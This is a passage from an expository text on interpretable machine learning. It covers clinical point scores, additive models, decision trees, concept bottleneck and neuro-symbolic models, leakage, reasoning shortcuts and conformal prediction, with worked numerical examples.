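| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

The total gives the risk.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure (%) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | over 95 |

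These percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + exp(3 − points)), so each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. A patient with a previous seizure and a one-sided pattern that repeats 2.5 times a second has three points and a risk of 50 per cent.

Struck and colleagues developed the score from 5,427 recordings of 4,772 patients. A patient who had a seizure scored higher than one who did not about 82 per cent of the time, and the predicted risks differed from the observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. In 2020, they tested the score on 2,111 other patients and concluded that one hour of recording is enough for patients who have had no seizure and whose EEG has no epileptic features, while patients with two or more points need at least 24 hours. Hospitals have used the score this way to decide which patients to keep monitoring.

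2HELPS2B is simple to compute, but a specialist first has to read the EEG. If one specialist judges that a pattern repeats 1.9 times a second and another judges 2.1, the patient's estimated risk can change from 27 to 50 per cent. An auditor can use the formula to work out exactly how much this disagreement changes the estimate, but not which specialist is right.

### Additive models and the asthma curve

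A point score gives a fixed number of points for each finding. An additive model can instead use a curve, so that the risk rises slowly up to a certain age and steeply afterwards. The explainable boosting machine, one of the most widely used additive models, starts with flat curves and adjusts them in small steps. The algorithm fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, then adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn and repeats the whole cycle many times. The model is readable because each feature has one curve, but the basic method does not penalize additional curves.

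Some additive models include terms for pairs of features. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure as choosing these pairs greedily. Their own method uses a large opaque model trained for tabular data, but only to find candidate feature combinations, so users can still inspect the resulting terms.

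A model for pneumonia shows why the curves are worth reading. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying and should go to hospital, and which could recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate method they tried. Another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew the rule was wrong and dangerous as a guide to care, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

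The researchers had good reason to suspect that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what other patterns of this kind the network had learned, so they chose not to use it on patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to these data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using 14,199 patients and an additive model that included terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also got care sooner or more intensively. Each pattern was visible in the model's charts, so nobody had to suspect it in advance to find it.

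The model was correct about what had happened to patients under the usual care, but it would be a mistake to use its predictions to withhold that care. An editor can fix the asthma term directly because it is separate from the other terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's other terms add up to −2.2 and asthma contributes −0.5. The risk is then 1 / (1 + exp(2.7)), or 6 per cent. Removing the asthma term raises it to 10 per cent. If doctors judge that asthma should count as a danger and set the term to +0.3, the risk becomes 13 per cent. A hospital that admits patients above 8 per cent would have sent this patient home before the correction.

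The data include too few untreated patients with asthma to estimate the right value for the edited term, so someone has to choose it from medical knowledge and record why. The edited model will also look less accurate on the old data, because patients with asthma did survive more often in those data. An auditor should not count that drop against the model. Wang, Kale and colleagues later built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors redraw such curves on screen and see which patients the changes affect.

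Retraining without the asthma column is a worse remedy, because other columns, such as wheezing or inhaler use, would partly identify the same patients. The algorithm could spread the false benefit over those columns, where it would be much harder to see.

### What readable models can still hide

Correlated features can also make a curve misleading even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose two blood tests, A and B, always gave the same value in training. The risk scores 0.5A + 0.5B and 2A − B then make identical predictions, but in the second, a high value of B appears to protect the patient. A doctor reading the curve for B alone could draw the wrong conclusion about the disease, and nobody would notice the problem until the two tests gave different values. If a new laboratory reports A = 1 and B = 3, for example, the first score is 2 and the second is −1.

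Including pairs of features makes the charts harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) notes that, in a model of bicycle rentals with pairs, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven surfaces. The paper proposes drawing separate curves instead, such as one for working days and one for days off. In a small study, 25 people answered questions more accurately from these curves than from the surfaces. However, if the effect of temperature switches to a different curve at a certain hour, the prediction can jump at that hour even though the curve for the hour itself is smooth. The paper marks these possible jumps on its charts.

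Single curves can be hard to judge too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the shapes learned by explainable boosting machines and similar methods are often too irregular for an expert to check against what is known. Koike's model allows only smooth hills and valleys, each over a pair of features. This makes it easier to judge whether a shape is plausible, although the true effect may not have that form.

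Thresholds look more familiar to doctors, but doctors may mistake them for diagnostic cutoffs. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) builds additive models from rules such as "bilirubin of at least 5.94". The upper limit of the normal range for this liver test is about 1.2. The algorithm chose 5.94 because severe disease was especially common above it in the data, and Zhao and Welsch warn against using their thresholds for diagnosis. By default, a missing measurement triggers no rule, so a patient whose bilirubin nobody measured gets the same points for it as a patient with a normal result. That may be reasonable, but the list of rules does not show it.

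A rule's label can also mislead. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on records of people whom New York police had stopped and then frisked or searched. One list predicts a weapon for anyone stopped at a transit authority location. Only about 5 per cent of the people in the records had a weapon, so the researchers resampled the training data until the two classes were about equal. If 80 per cent of a group had a weapon in the balanced data, the real rate would be only about 17 per cent. A police officer could not tell this from the label "predict weapon".

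A reader can find other faults by inspecting the model. Rudin's rule list for predicting arrest distinguishes three age groups, two sexes and three ranges of prior offences, so checking 18 cases covers everyone.

| Age and sex | 0 or 1 prior offences | 2 or 3 | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, male | arrest | arrest | arrest |
| 18 to 20, female | no arrest | no arrest | arrest |
| 21 to 23, male | no arrest | arrest | arrest |
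| 21 to 23, female | no arrest | arrest | arrest |
| 24 or over, male | no arrest | no arrest | arrest |
| 24 or over, female | no arrest | no arrest | arrest |

The list predicts "arrest" for a man of 19 with a clean record, but not for a woman of 19 with the same record. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts "no arrest" at 20, "arrest" from her 21st birthday and "no arrest" again once she turns 24. A judge would probably find either pattern hard to defend. Angelino and colleagues say that their models are unsuitable for making policy because they are not causal and ignore the different consequences of false positives and false negatives. Because the list is readable, a defence lawyer can object to a specific rule, though this does not make the list acceptable.

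### Redundant tests and exhaustive checks

Even a perfectly sound tree can give poor reasons. Here is the smallest possible tree for the lender who approves anyone with a guarantor, or with both a steady income and a clean record:

| Leaf | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | guarantor | approve |
| 2 | no guarantor, no steady income | decline |
| 3 | no guarantor, steady income, clean record | approve |
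| 4 | no guarantor, steady income, no clean record | decline |

An applicant who reaches leaf 3 would read that the lender approved her because she has an income, a clean record and no guarantor. The last condition is an absurd reason for approval, and it is also redundant. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that such redundancy is common, even in trees that an algorithm has made as small as possible.

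They also show that a program can remove it quickly. The program drops one condition at a time, as in any search for an abductive explanation, but it only has to check the leaves with the other label, so it needs no solver. Without the condition about the guarantor, the applicant's income still keeps her out of leaf 2 and her clean record still keeps her out of leaf 4, which leaves the familiar sufficient explanation {income, record}. The lender can keep using the tree for decisions and send out these shorter reasons.

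The same kind of check can establish that a tree meets a safety requirement for every possible input. Suppose a tree controls a pump.

| Leaf | Conditions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | temperature above 90 °C | stop |
| 2 | temperature up to 90 °C, pressure up to 8 bar | run |
| 3 | temperature up to 90 °C, pressure above 8 bar, strong vibration | stop |
| 4 | temperature up to 90 °C, pressure above 8 bar, weak vibration | run |

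The pump must stop above 95 °C. Only leaves 2 and 4 let it run, and both apply only at 90 °C or below, so the tree always meets this requirement. The pump must also stop above 10 bar. Leaf 2 meets this requirement, but leaf 4 would let the pump run at 12 bar when vibration is weak. An engineer can fix this by adding a test to leaf 4, then check the new tree in the same way. Testing the tree on a thousand recorded readings might have missed the fault if none of them combined high pressure with weak vibration.

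A computer can check every leaf of a tree with 1,024 leaves almost instantly. If the tree is small, an assessor can check it by hand and trace each requirement to particular leaves, which is close to what functional safety standards require. Checking every case this way is not feasible for a vote among 100 trees with eight leaves each, because a decision can involve any of up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Checking such a model takes an automated solver, as it does for a neural network, and the solver may not finish.

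The check covers only the tree. If the pressure sensor sticks at 6 bar, a cool pump will stay in leaf 2 and keep running whatever the actual pressure is.

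## Logical rules over concepts that a neural network detects

The tree that controlled the pump could test "pressure above 8 bar" because a sensor supplied the pressure as a number. A camera supplies only the colours of millions of pixels. A rule that starts with "if pixel 40,318 is red" is not useful, because that pixel may show a traffic light in one frame and a parked car in the next. Similarly, a microphone records thousands of values a second, and no single value indicates "breaking glass".

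Concept-based methods therefore use a neural network to detect named concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and then a readable step to assign the label. IAIA-BL similarly estimated malignancy from types of margin. An auditor can check the readable step as thoroughly as the pump's tree, but the check is of little use if the "pedestrian" concept does not detect pedestrians.

### Concept bottleneck models

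Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the design as two functions. A network g turns the input x into concept scores, and f turns those scores into the prediction:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The concepts form a "bottleneck" because the prediction depends on the input only through them. Training requires examples annotated with both the label and the concepts. For one test, Koh and colleagues used about 36,000 knee X-rays on which radiologists had graded arthritis from 0 to 3 and assessed ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For another, they used photographs of the 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

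The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the X-rays, the typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the best version mislabelled 19.9 per cent of photographs, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary network. With X-rays, a concept model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

The main attraction is that an expert can correct a concept when the model is in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f computes

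grade = 0.2 + 0.5 · narrowing + 0.3 · bone spurs

and the network scores narrowing as 2 and bone spurs as 3. The predicted grade is 2.1. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spurs are a flaw in the image sets them to 0, and the grade falls to 1.2. With a saliency map, she could have seen that something was wrong but could not have put it right.

Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections without a radiologist, by replacing the predicted concepts with the recorded ones. The result therefore shows what corrections could achieve if the person making them agreed with the records. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for a similar reason. They assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

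However, correcting predicted concepts to their true values slightly increased the error when training gave the concepts too little weight compared with the label. In the X-ray experiments, f was itself a three-layer neural network, which is harder to read than a weighted sum. A weighted sum was about as accurate before any corrections but gained less from them, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

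Later versions try to reduce the work of labelling concepts or the loss of accuracy. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes models that start from a list of concept words and use CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, to represent each word as a vector. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, replace each concept score with a vector. For every input, the network produces one vector for the concept's presence and another for its absence, then mixes them according to the concept's probability. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks. However, the vectors can contain much more information than whether the concept is present, and an expert who corrects the concept only chooses between two vectors that she cannot interpret.

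### Probabilistic logic

A concept bottleneck model learns its final step from data. When the rule is already known, as in traffic law, people can write it by hand. For example, a vehicle must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead. Ordinary logic requires each condition to be either true or false, but a network gives only probabilities, such as 0.7 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian.

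*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) combines neural networks and logical rules in a programming language. A DeepProbLog program treats the network's outputs as the probabilities that facts are true. It calculates the probability of a conclusion by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false facts from which the conclusion follows. If the facts are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its true and false facts.

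| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.7 · 0.8 = 0.56 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06 | stop |
| no | no | 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24 | go |

The probability of "stop" is 0.14 + 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.76. An auditor can check this sum and see that most of it comes from the red light.

The result depends on the assumption that red lights and pedestrians appear independently. If pedestrians appeared only when the light was red, the probability of "stop" would be 0.70, and if pedestrians never appeared at a red light, it would be 0.90. The result also depends on the network's probabilities being calibrated, which the logic cannot ensure. A vehicle should presumably stop at a much lower probability than 0.5, so someone still has to choose a threshold.

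The program can also train the network using only the final labels. If the network gives a red light probability r = 0.7 and a pedestrian probability p = 0.2, the probability of "stop" is r + p − rp. A small increase in r raises this probability by 1 − p = 0.8 times that increase, and a small increase in p raises it by 1 − r = 0.3 times that increase. If the right action was "stop", training adjusts the network's weights to raise both r and p.

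Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network this way on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. It learned to recognise single digits, and the program could then add three-digit numbers without further training. An ordinary network trained on the same pairs learned more slowly and was less accurate. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) applies the same language to sound.

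### Learning rules from examples

Inductive logic programming, a field that Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, learns the rules themselves. The algorithm receives known facts about each example and searches for rules that cover the positive examples but not the negative ones. Suppose it has three street scenes:

| Scene | Facts | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a pedestrian ahead | stop |
| 2 | a pedestrian on the pavement | go |
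| 3 | a plastic bag ahead | go |

The rule "always stop" covers all three scenes, so the algorithm adds conditions. "Stop if some object X is a pedestrian" still covers scene 2, and "stop if some object X is ahead" still covers scene 3. "Stop if some object X is a pedestrian and X is ahead" covers only scene 1, so the algorithm keeps it.

The variable X distinguishes this from learning a rule list for a table. Suppose a new scene has a pedestrian on the pavement and a plastic bag ahead. A table with the columns "pedestrian present" and "something ahead" would contain "yes" in both, as for scene 1. The learned rule requires the same object to be both a pedestrian and ahead, so it lets the vehicle proceed.

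Some of the facts a neural network supplies will be wrong, and a search that requires rules to fit every example could reject a good rule because of one misread scene. Manhaeve and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Evans and Grefenstette for handling noisy data, which learns rules by gradual adjustment, the way a neural network learns its weights.

More modestly, DeepProbLog can use training to fill gaps in a program that a person has mostly written. In one test, a sorting program was missing the step that decides when to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of at most six numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 perfectly. However, a small neural network fills the gap, so the result is less readable than a learned rule.

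### Leakage

All these methods assume that a concept's score contains information about that concept only. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give an example in which this assumption fails. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If training rewards the model for correct recommendations, the model may encode clues about the spread in the tumour grade score.

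Suppose the score for "high grade" is 0.91 when the cancer has not spread and 0.99 when it has. A doctor would read both as "yes", but the final step can produce different outputs for them. A doctor who changes 0.91 to 1, meaning only to confirm the grade, would then change the recommendation to one for cancer that has spread.

Researchers call this leakage. Formally, the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the label Y than the true concept C does:

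I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Scores can also leak information about other concepts.

*GlanceNets* (2022) describes a test for leakage that uses concepts that should be useless. A network learns to detect the digits 4 and 5. A second classifier then has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the network's scores for those two digits, on images that contain no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is always "no", so any accuracy above 50 per cent must come from leakage.

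Another test replaces the fractional ("soft") scores with yes-or-no ("hard") values. On the AmbiguousBlobs dataset, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports 99.5 per cent accuracy with soft scores and 48.6 per cent with hard ones. The classifier therefore got about half of the labels right only because it used information in the soft scores that the hard values lack. Measuring concept accuracy would not reveal this, since scores of 0.91 and 0.99 both count as correct.

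The most direct remedy for leakage is to pass on only hard values and train the concept network without the labels. Parisini and colleagues say that such a model cannot leak, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may occur with any form of concept. Training may explain the difference, because a network that learns from the labels could encode extra information even in yes-or-no values. Parisini and colleagues name an incomplete set of concepts as another cause of leakage, so a developer could add the missing ones, such as a scan result that shows whether the cancer has spread.

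Some developers instead give the final step a bypass, a direct connection to the input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that concept-based models can lose a lot of accuracy when the final step relies on the concepts alone. A bypass can also make a leakage score misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, the extra information about the label that the concepts carried, in four kinds of model, each trained once. The ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and a model called ECBM 0.002. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts do not explain the label.

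### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also learn the wrong concepts and still give the right labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. Its example is a vehicle with the same stop rule, whose network classifies pedestrians as red lights. The vehicle still stops whenever it should, so its labels are all correct. But if the network is reused in an ambulance with an extra rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians during emergencies.

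Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the possible shortcuts. For the stop rule, a scene can contain a red light, a pedestrian, both or neither. The first three all mean "stop", so the network could read each of them as any of the three without changing the label, but it has to read "neither" correctly. This gives 3 · 3 · 3 · 1 = 27 ways to read the scenes and always produce the right label, and 26 of them misidentify at least one kind of scene. More training scenes would not help, because the count already assumes that training includes all four kinds.

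In one experiment, the network saw pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum. It saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. A network that reads a 4 as 3 and an 8 as 9 still gets the sum of 12 right. One network trained with a "semantic loss", a penalty for outputs that break the rule of addition, had an F1 score of 99.3 per cent for the sums but 0.2 per cent for the digits. The problem also appeared in real driving scenes with 21 concepts, where DeepProbLog scored 71.4 per cent for the actions and 39.4 per cent for the concepts.

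The researchers tried several remedies on the digit pairs. They labelled some concepts directly, required the network to redraw the image from its concepts, and encouraged it to use all ten digits about equally often. The table gives the F1 score for the digits as a percentage. Logic tensor networks are another way of training with rules.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
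|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Some concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Redrawing the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal use of digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough, and models trained with the semantic loss still learned poor concepts when all three were combined. In the driving scenes, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 per cent but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2 per cent.

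Training on a second task worked better. In another experiment with digits, networks trained to predict both the sum and the product scored at least 98 per cent on the digits with all three methods, whereas those trained on sums alone scored about zero. However, developers may not be able to find a suitable second task for street scenes.

Processing each concept separately can also help prevent shortcuts. Even when the training data included every pair of digits, 83 to 100 per cent of successful training runs learned a shortcut, but none did when the same network processed each digit separately. Separating concepts is harder in traffic, where the light and the pedestrian are in the same picture.

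*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, the stop rule stays the same if "red light" and "pedestrian" are swapped. A developer could look for such symmetries before training, and a few labels may then be enough to break them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes one labelled image per digit as an anchor. One picture would hardly represent all pedestrians, but it makes sense to concentrate labelling on the concept whose confusion would do the most harm. If the training data label pedestrians correctly in every kind of scene, the 27 readings of the stop rule fall to 4, and the ambulance recognises the pedestrian in all of them.

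Shortcuts also undermine formal proofs about a system. As Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a program might prove that a vehicle always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true, but this does not guarantee that the vehicle stops for pedestrians if the concept means something else. An auditor should therefore test each concept on labelled images, including unusual combinations such as a pedestrian at a green light.

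### Fuzzy rules on a gastrointestinal image model

Concept labels are expensive in medicine, so it would be useful to get rules from a network trained without them. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) try this with images of the digestive tract. They use a vision transformer that other researchers trained on GastroNet-5M, a large collection of such images, and freeze its weights. For comparison, they repeat the experiments with a transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

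The transformer turns each image into 196 patch vectors. A clustering program groups the vectors of normal and abnormal tissue separately, and the centre of each group becomes a prototype. The method then describes a new patch's similarity to each prototype as Low, Medium or High. These words are fuzzy, meaning that they apply by degrees, so a similarity of 0.7 might be High to degree 0.6 and Medium to degree 0.4. For each class, the method calculates

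evidence = average over the class's prototypes of (similarity · degree of the best-fitting word)

and the patch gets the class with more evidence. An image counts as abnormal if at least half of its patches do.

One of the resulting rules is "if similarity to abnormal prototype 6 is High and similarity to normal prototype 1 is Low, the patch is abnormal". On KID, a collection of images from swallowed camera capsules, the method produced 35 rules, each with at most six conditions.

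Vasilakakis and Iakovidis compared the rules with three other classifiers that used the same frozen features. The linear classifier uses a weighted sum of the features, and the support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries. On KID and Kvasir-v2 (a set of endoscopy images), the classifiers judge whether an image is abnormal, and the scores are areas under the ROC curve. On Kvasir-SEG, they mark polyps and are scored by Dice, which is 1 if the marked and true areas match exactly. Each cell gives the result with GastroNet features, then with ImageNet features.

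| Classifier | KID | Kvasir-v2 | Kvasir-SEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.99, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.64 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.84, 0.72 |
| Linear classifier | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.84, 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.57 |

The researchers conclude that interpretability did not significantly reduce accuracy. This is nearly right with GastroNet features, where the rules scored at most 0.03 below the best classifier, but with ImageNet features they scored 0.05 to 0.08 below it. The comparison also leaves out networks trained specifically for these tasks, which might do better than any classifier on frozen features.

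The rules are much less meaningful to people than their wording suggests. "High" describes closeness in latent space, and "abnormal prototype 6" is not a clinical finding like an ulcer or a bleeding vessel. As with ProtoPNet, the user sees a real patch for each prototype but has to work out what it stands for. For KID and Kvasir-v2, the researchers labelled every patch of an abnormal image "abnormal", including patches of healthy tissue. They acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the surroundings of a lesion.

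The rules may still be useful for finding faults. They classified an average of 85 of the 196 patches as abnormal in artificial polyp images generated by StyleGAN, compared with 124 in images of real polyps. Abnormal prototype 6 was the closest match for 10 per cent of patches in real polyps and for none in the artificial ones, so a developer would know what kind of tissue was missing. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis have yet to test the rules with clinicians. A gastroenterologist might be able to name what prototype 6 shows, but someone would then have to check that the name fits the other patches the network scores as similar.

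## Measuring uncertainty with cases, prototypes and rules

Most of the classifiers described so far label every input, even one unlike anything in their training data. People who rely on them also need to know when a label is doubtful, and why. A case base can show whether a label is doubtful because the most similar past cases disagree or because there are no similar cases.

The pump monitor's earlier reading, 0.5 for temperature and 0.4 for vibration, has close neighbours with different labels. Case F, a "stop", is 0.10 away, and B and C, both "run", are 0.22 away. Suppose the temperature sensor fails and reports −1, far below its normal range of 0 to 1, while vibration is 0.1. The three nearest cases are then A, B and C, all "run". This unanimous vote looks more convincing than the earlier split one, but it is worthless because the nearest case is 1.2 away, whereas every stored case has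 another within 0.29.

If a reading's close neighbours disagree, temperature and vibration may not be enough to decide, and another measurement, such as bearing noise, could help more than additional cases. If every case is far from the reading, the engineer should check the sensor and, if the reading is genuine, find out what the pump needs and store the answer as a new case. Researchers call the first kind of doubt "aleatoric", meaning that more data would not remove it, and the second "epistemic", meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge.

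### Why softmax scores are not enough

A neural network usually expresses its confidence as softmax scores. It computes a raw score z for each class, then converts these into numbers that add up to 1:

softmax score of class j = exp(zⱼ) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that two classes can get equal scores either because the input is ambiguous or because the network has never seen anything like it. A very simple classifier shows the problem. Let the raw score for "run" be 0, and let the raw score for "stop" be

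10 · temperature + 10 · vibration − 9

This labels all six pump cases correctly. The table shows what it does with three new readings.

| Temperature, vibration | Distance to nearest case | Softmax score for "run" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0, 0.9 | 0.67 | 50% |
| −1, 0.1 | 1.20 | over 99.9999% |

The score depends on a reading's distance from the boundary between the classes, not its distance from past cases. An ambiguous reading and an unfamiliar one both get 50 per cent, and the failed sensor's reading gets near certainty. Deep networks have more complicated boundaries but can fail in the same way. Papernot and McDaniel note that these networks often give higher scores to wrong labels on maliciously altered images than to right labels on the originals.

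Softmax scores can also be badly calibrated on ordinary inputs. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) built classifiers on a vision transformer in *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*. The classifiers' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 28.9 on CIFAR-100.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one, with a limit on how often such sets will miss the right label. Shafer and Vovk (2007) explain in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that the method can be added to any classifier, including nearest neighbours, decision trees and neural networks. For each possible label, the method measures how unusual the new input would look among the past cases if it had that label.

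This requires a score for oddness, known as a nonconformity score. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) gives one that suits a case base:

score = (distance to the nearest case with the same label) / (distance to the nearest case with a different label)

A low score means that the label fits the nearby cases. The program scores the stored cases in the same way. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) warns that the program must exclude each case from the search for its own neighbours, because otherwise the nearest case with the same label would always be the case itself, at distance 0.

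If the new pump reading is labelled "stop", its nearest "stop" is F at 0.100 and its nearest "run" is B or C at 0.224, so its score is 0.45. The trial label also affects the scores of the stored cases. For example, B's nearest "stop" is now the new reading instead of F, which raises B's score from 0.45 to 0.63.

| Case | Score if the new reading is "stop" | Score if the new reading is "run" |
|---|---|---|
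| A (run) | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| B (run) | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| C (run) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| D (stop) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| E (stop) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| F (stop) | 0.35 | 2.83 |
| New reading | 0.45 | 2.24 |

The p-value of a label is the share of all cases, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one. Under "stop", A, B, C and the new reading score at least that high, so the p-value is 4/7. Under "run", only F and the new reading do, so it is 2/7. For a permitted error rate ε, the program returns every label whose p-value is greater than ε.

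At 90 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1, so the monitor returns both "stop" and "run". It would return "stop" alone only if the engineer lowered the confidence to 71 per cent, or 1 − 2/7. Six past cases can never rule out a label at 90 per cent, because the new reading counts towards its own p-value, so the p-value is at least 1/7. Ruling out a label takes at least 9 past cases at 90 per cent confidence and 99 at 99 per cent.

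The set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging population meet this condition. Exchangeability makes the new case's score equally likely to have any rank among the seven scores, so the right label has a p-value of 1/7 or less at most one time in seven.

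Shafer and Vovk stress that the guarantee holds whatever score the developer chooses. A poor score only makes the sets larger and less useful. The score could therefore come from one of the uncalibrated warning signs in earlier sections, such as the strength of an argument or the number of prototypes in a sufficient explanation.

The 90 per cent guarantee applies to the method over many predictions, not to any single set. For example, when there are only two possible labels, a set with both always includes the right one, and an empty set never does. An engineer who sees either set for a pump therefore knows that 90 per cent is not the probability that it contains the right label.

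The score also determines which kind of doubt the monitor can report. The ratio is close to 1 both for a reading midway between two nearby cases and for a reading very far from all of them. A developer can instead use only the distance to the nearest case with the same label. Each cell in this table gives the p-value for "stop", then for "run".

| Reading | Ratio score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
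| Neighbours disagree (0.5, 0.4) | 4/7, 2/7 | 7/7, 5/7 |
| Failed sensor (−1, 0.1) | 1/7, 2/7 | 1/7, 1/7 |

When the monitor uses plain distance, both labels look plausible for the ambiguous reading, and both look as odd as possible for the failed sensor. Given enough past cases, it would return both labels for the ambiguous reading and none for the failed sensor, so the engineer could tell the two problems apart.

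### Neighbours inside a neural network

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours method (2018) was an early attempt to give neural networks this kind of warning. At each layer of a trained network, it finds the training examples whose vectors are closest to the input's. For each label it considers, it then counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains that the method compares this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. If 12 neighbours have labels other than the predicted one, and 30 of 1,000 calibration examples had a count of at least 12, the prediction's "credibility" is about 3 per cent.

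Papernot and McDaniel report credibility below 10 per cent on distorted images and images of classes absent from training, compared with softmax scores of 20 to 50 per cent from an ordinary network. The two scales are not really comparable. Credibility is a p-value, so up to one ordinary image in ten may also fall below 10 per cent. The method also counts the neighbours' labels but ignores how far away the neighbours are. It would assign full confidence to the failed sensor's reading, because A, B and C have the same label. Checking several layers makes accidental agreement less likely but does not rule it out.

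Font, Jorro-Aragoneses and Alaíz (2025), in *A Framework for Uncertainty Quantification Based on Nearest Neighbors Across Layers*, look at how the neighbours change from layer to layer. Their "decision change" records whether the neighbours' most common label differs between one layer and the next. Their "layer uncertainty" is the entropy of the labels within a layer:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of neighbours with label c. It is 0 if all the neighbours agree. For one handwritten digit, the five nearest neighbours in the first layer were three 8s, a 4 and a 9, with an entropy of 0.95. In the last layer they were four 9s and a 7, with an entropy of 0.50. The network had become surer, but it had also changed from 8 to 9 on the way.

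The researchers trained a small network on each of two datasets, then fitted weighted sums of these measures to predict which of the network's labels were wrong. In the table, the area under the ROC curve is the chance that a correct label gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The area under the precision-recall curve shows how well the measure identifies wrong labels, and is higher when fewer correct labels are flagged with them. Both areas are percentages.

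| Measure | MNIST: ROC area | MNIST: precision-recall area | CIFAR-10: ROC area | CIFAR-10: precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.0 | 34.0 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| Decision change and layer uncertainty | 92.8 | 26.8 | 73.5 | 57.6 |
| All three | 92.9 | 27.9 | 73.8 | 58.0 |

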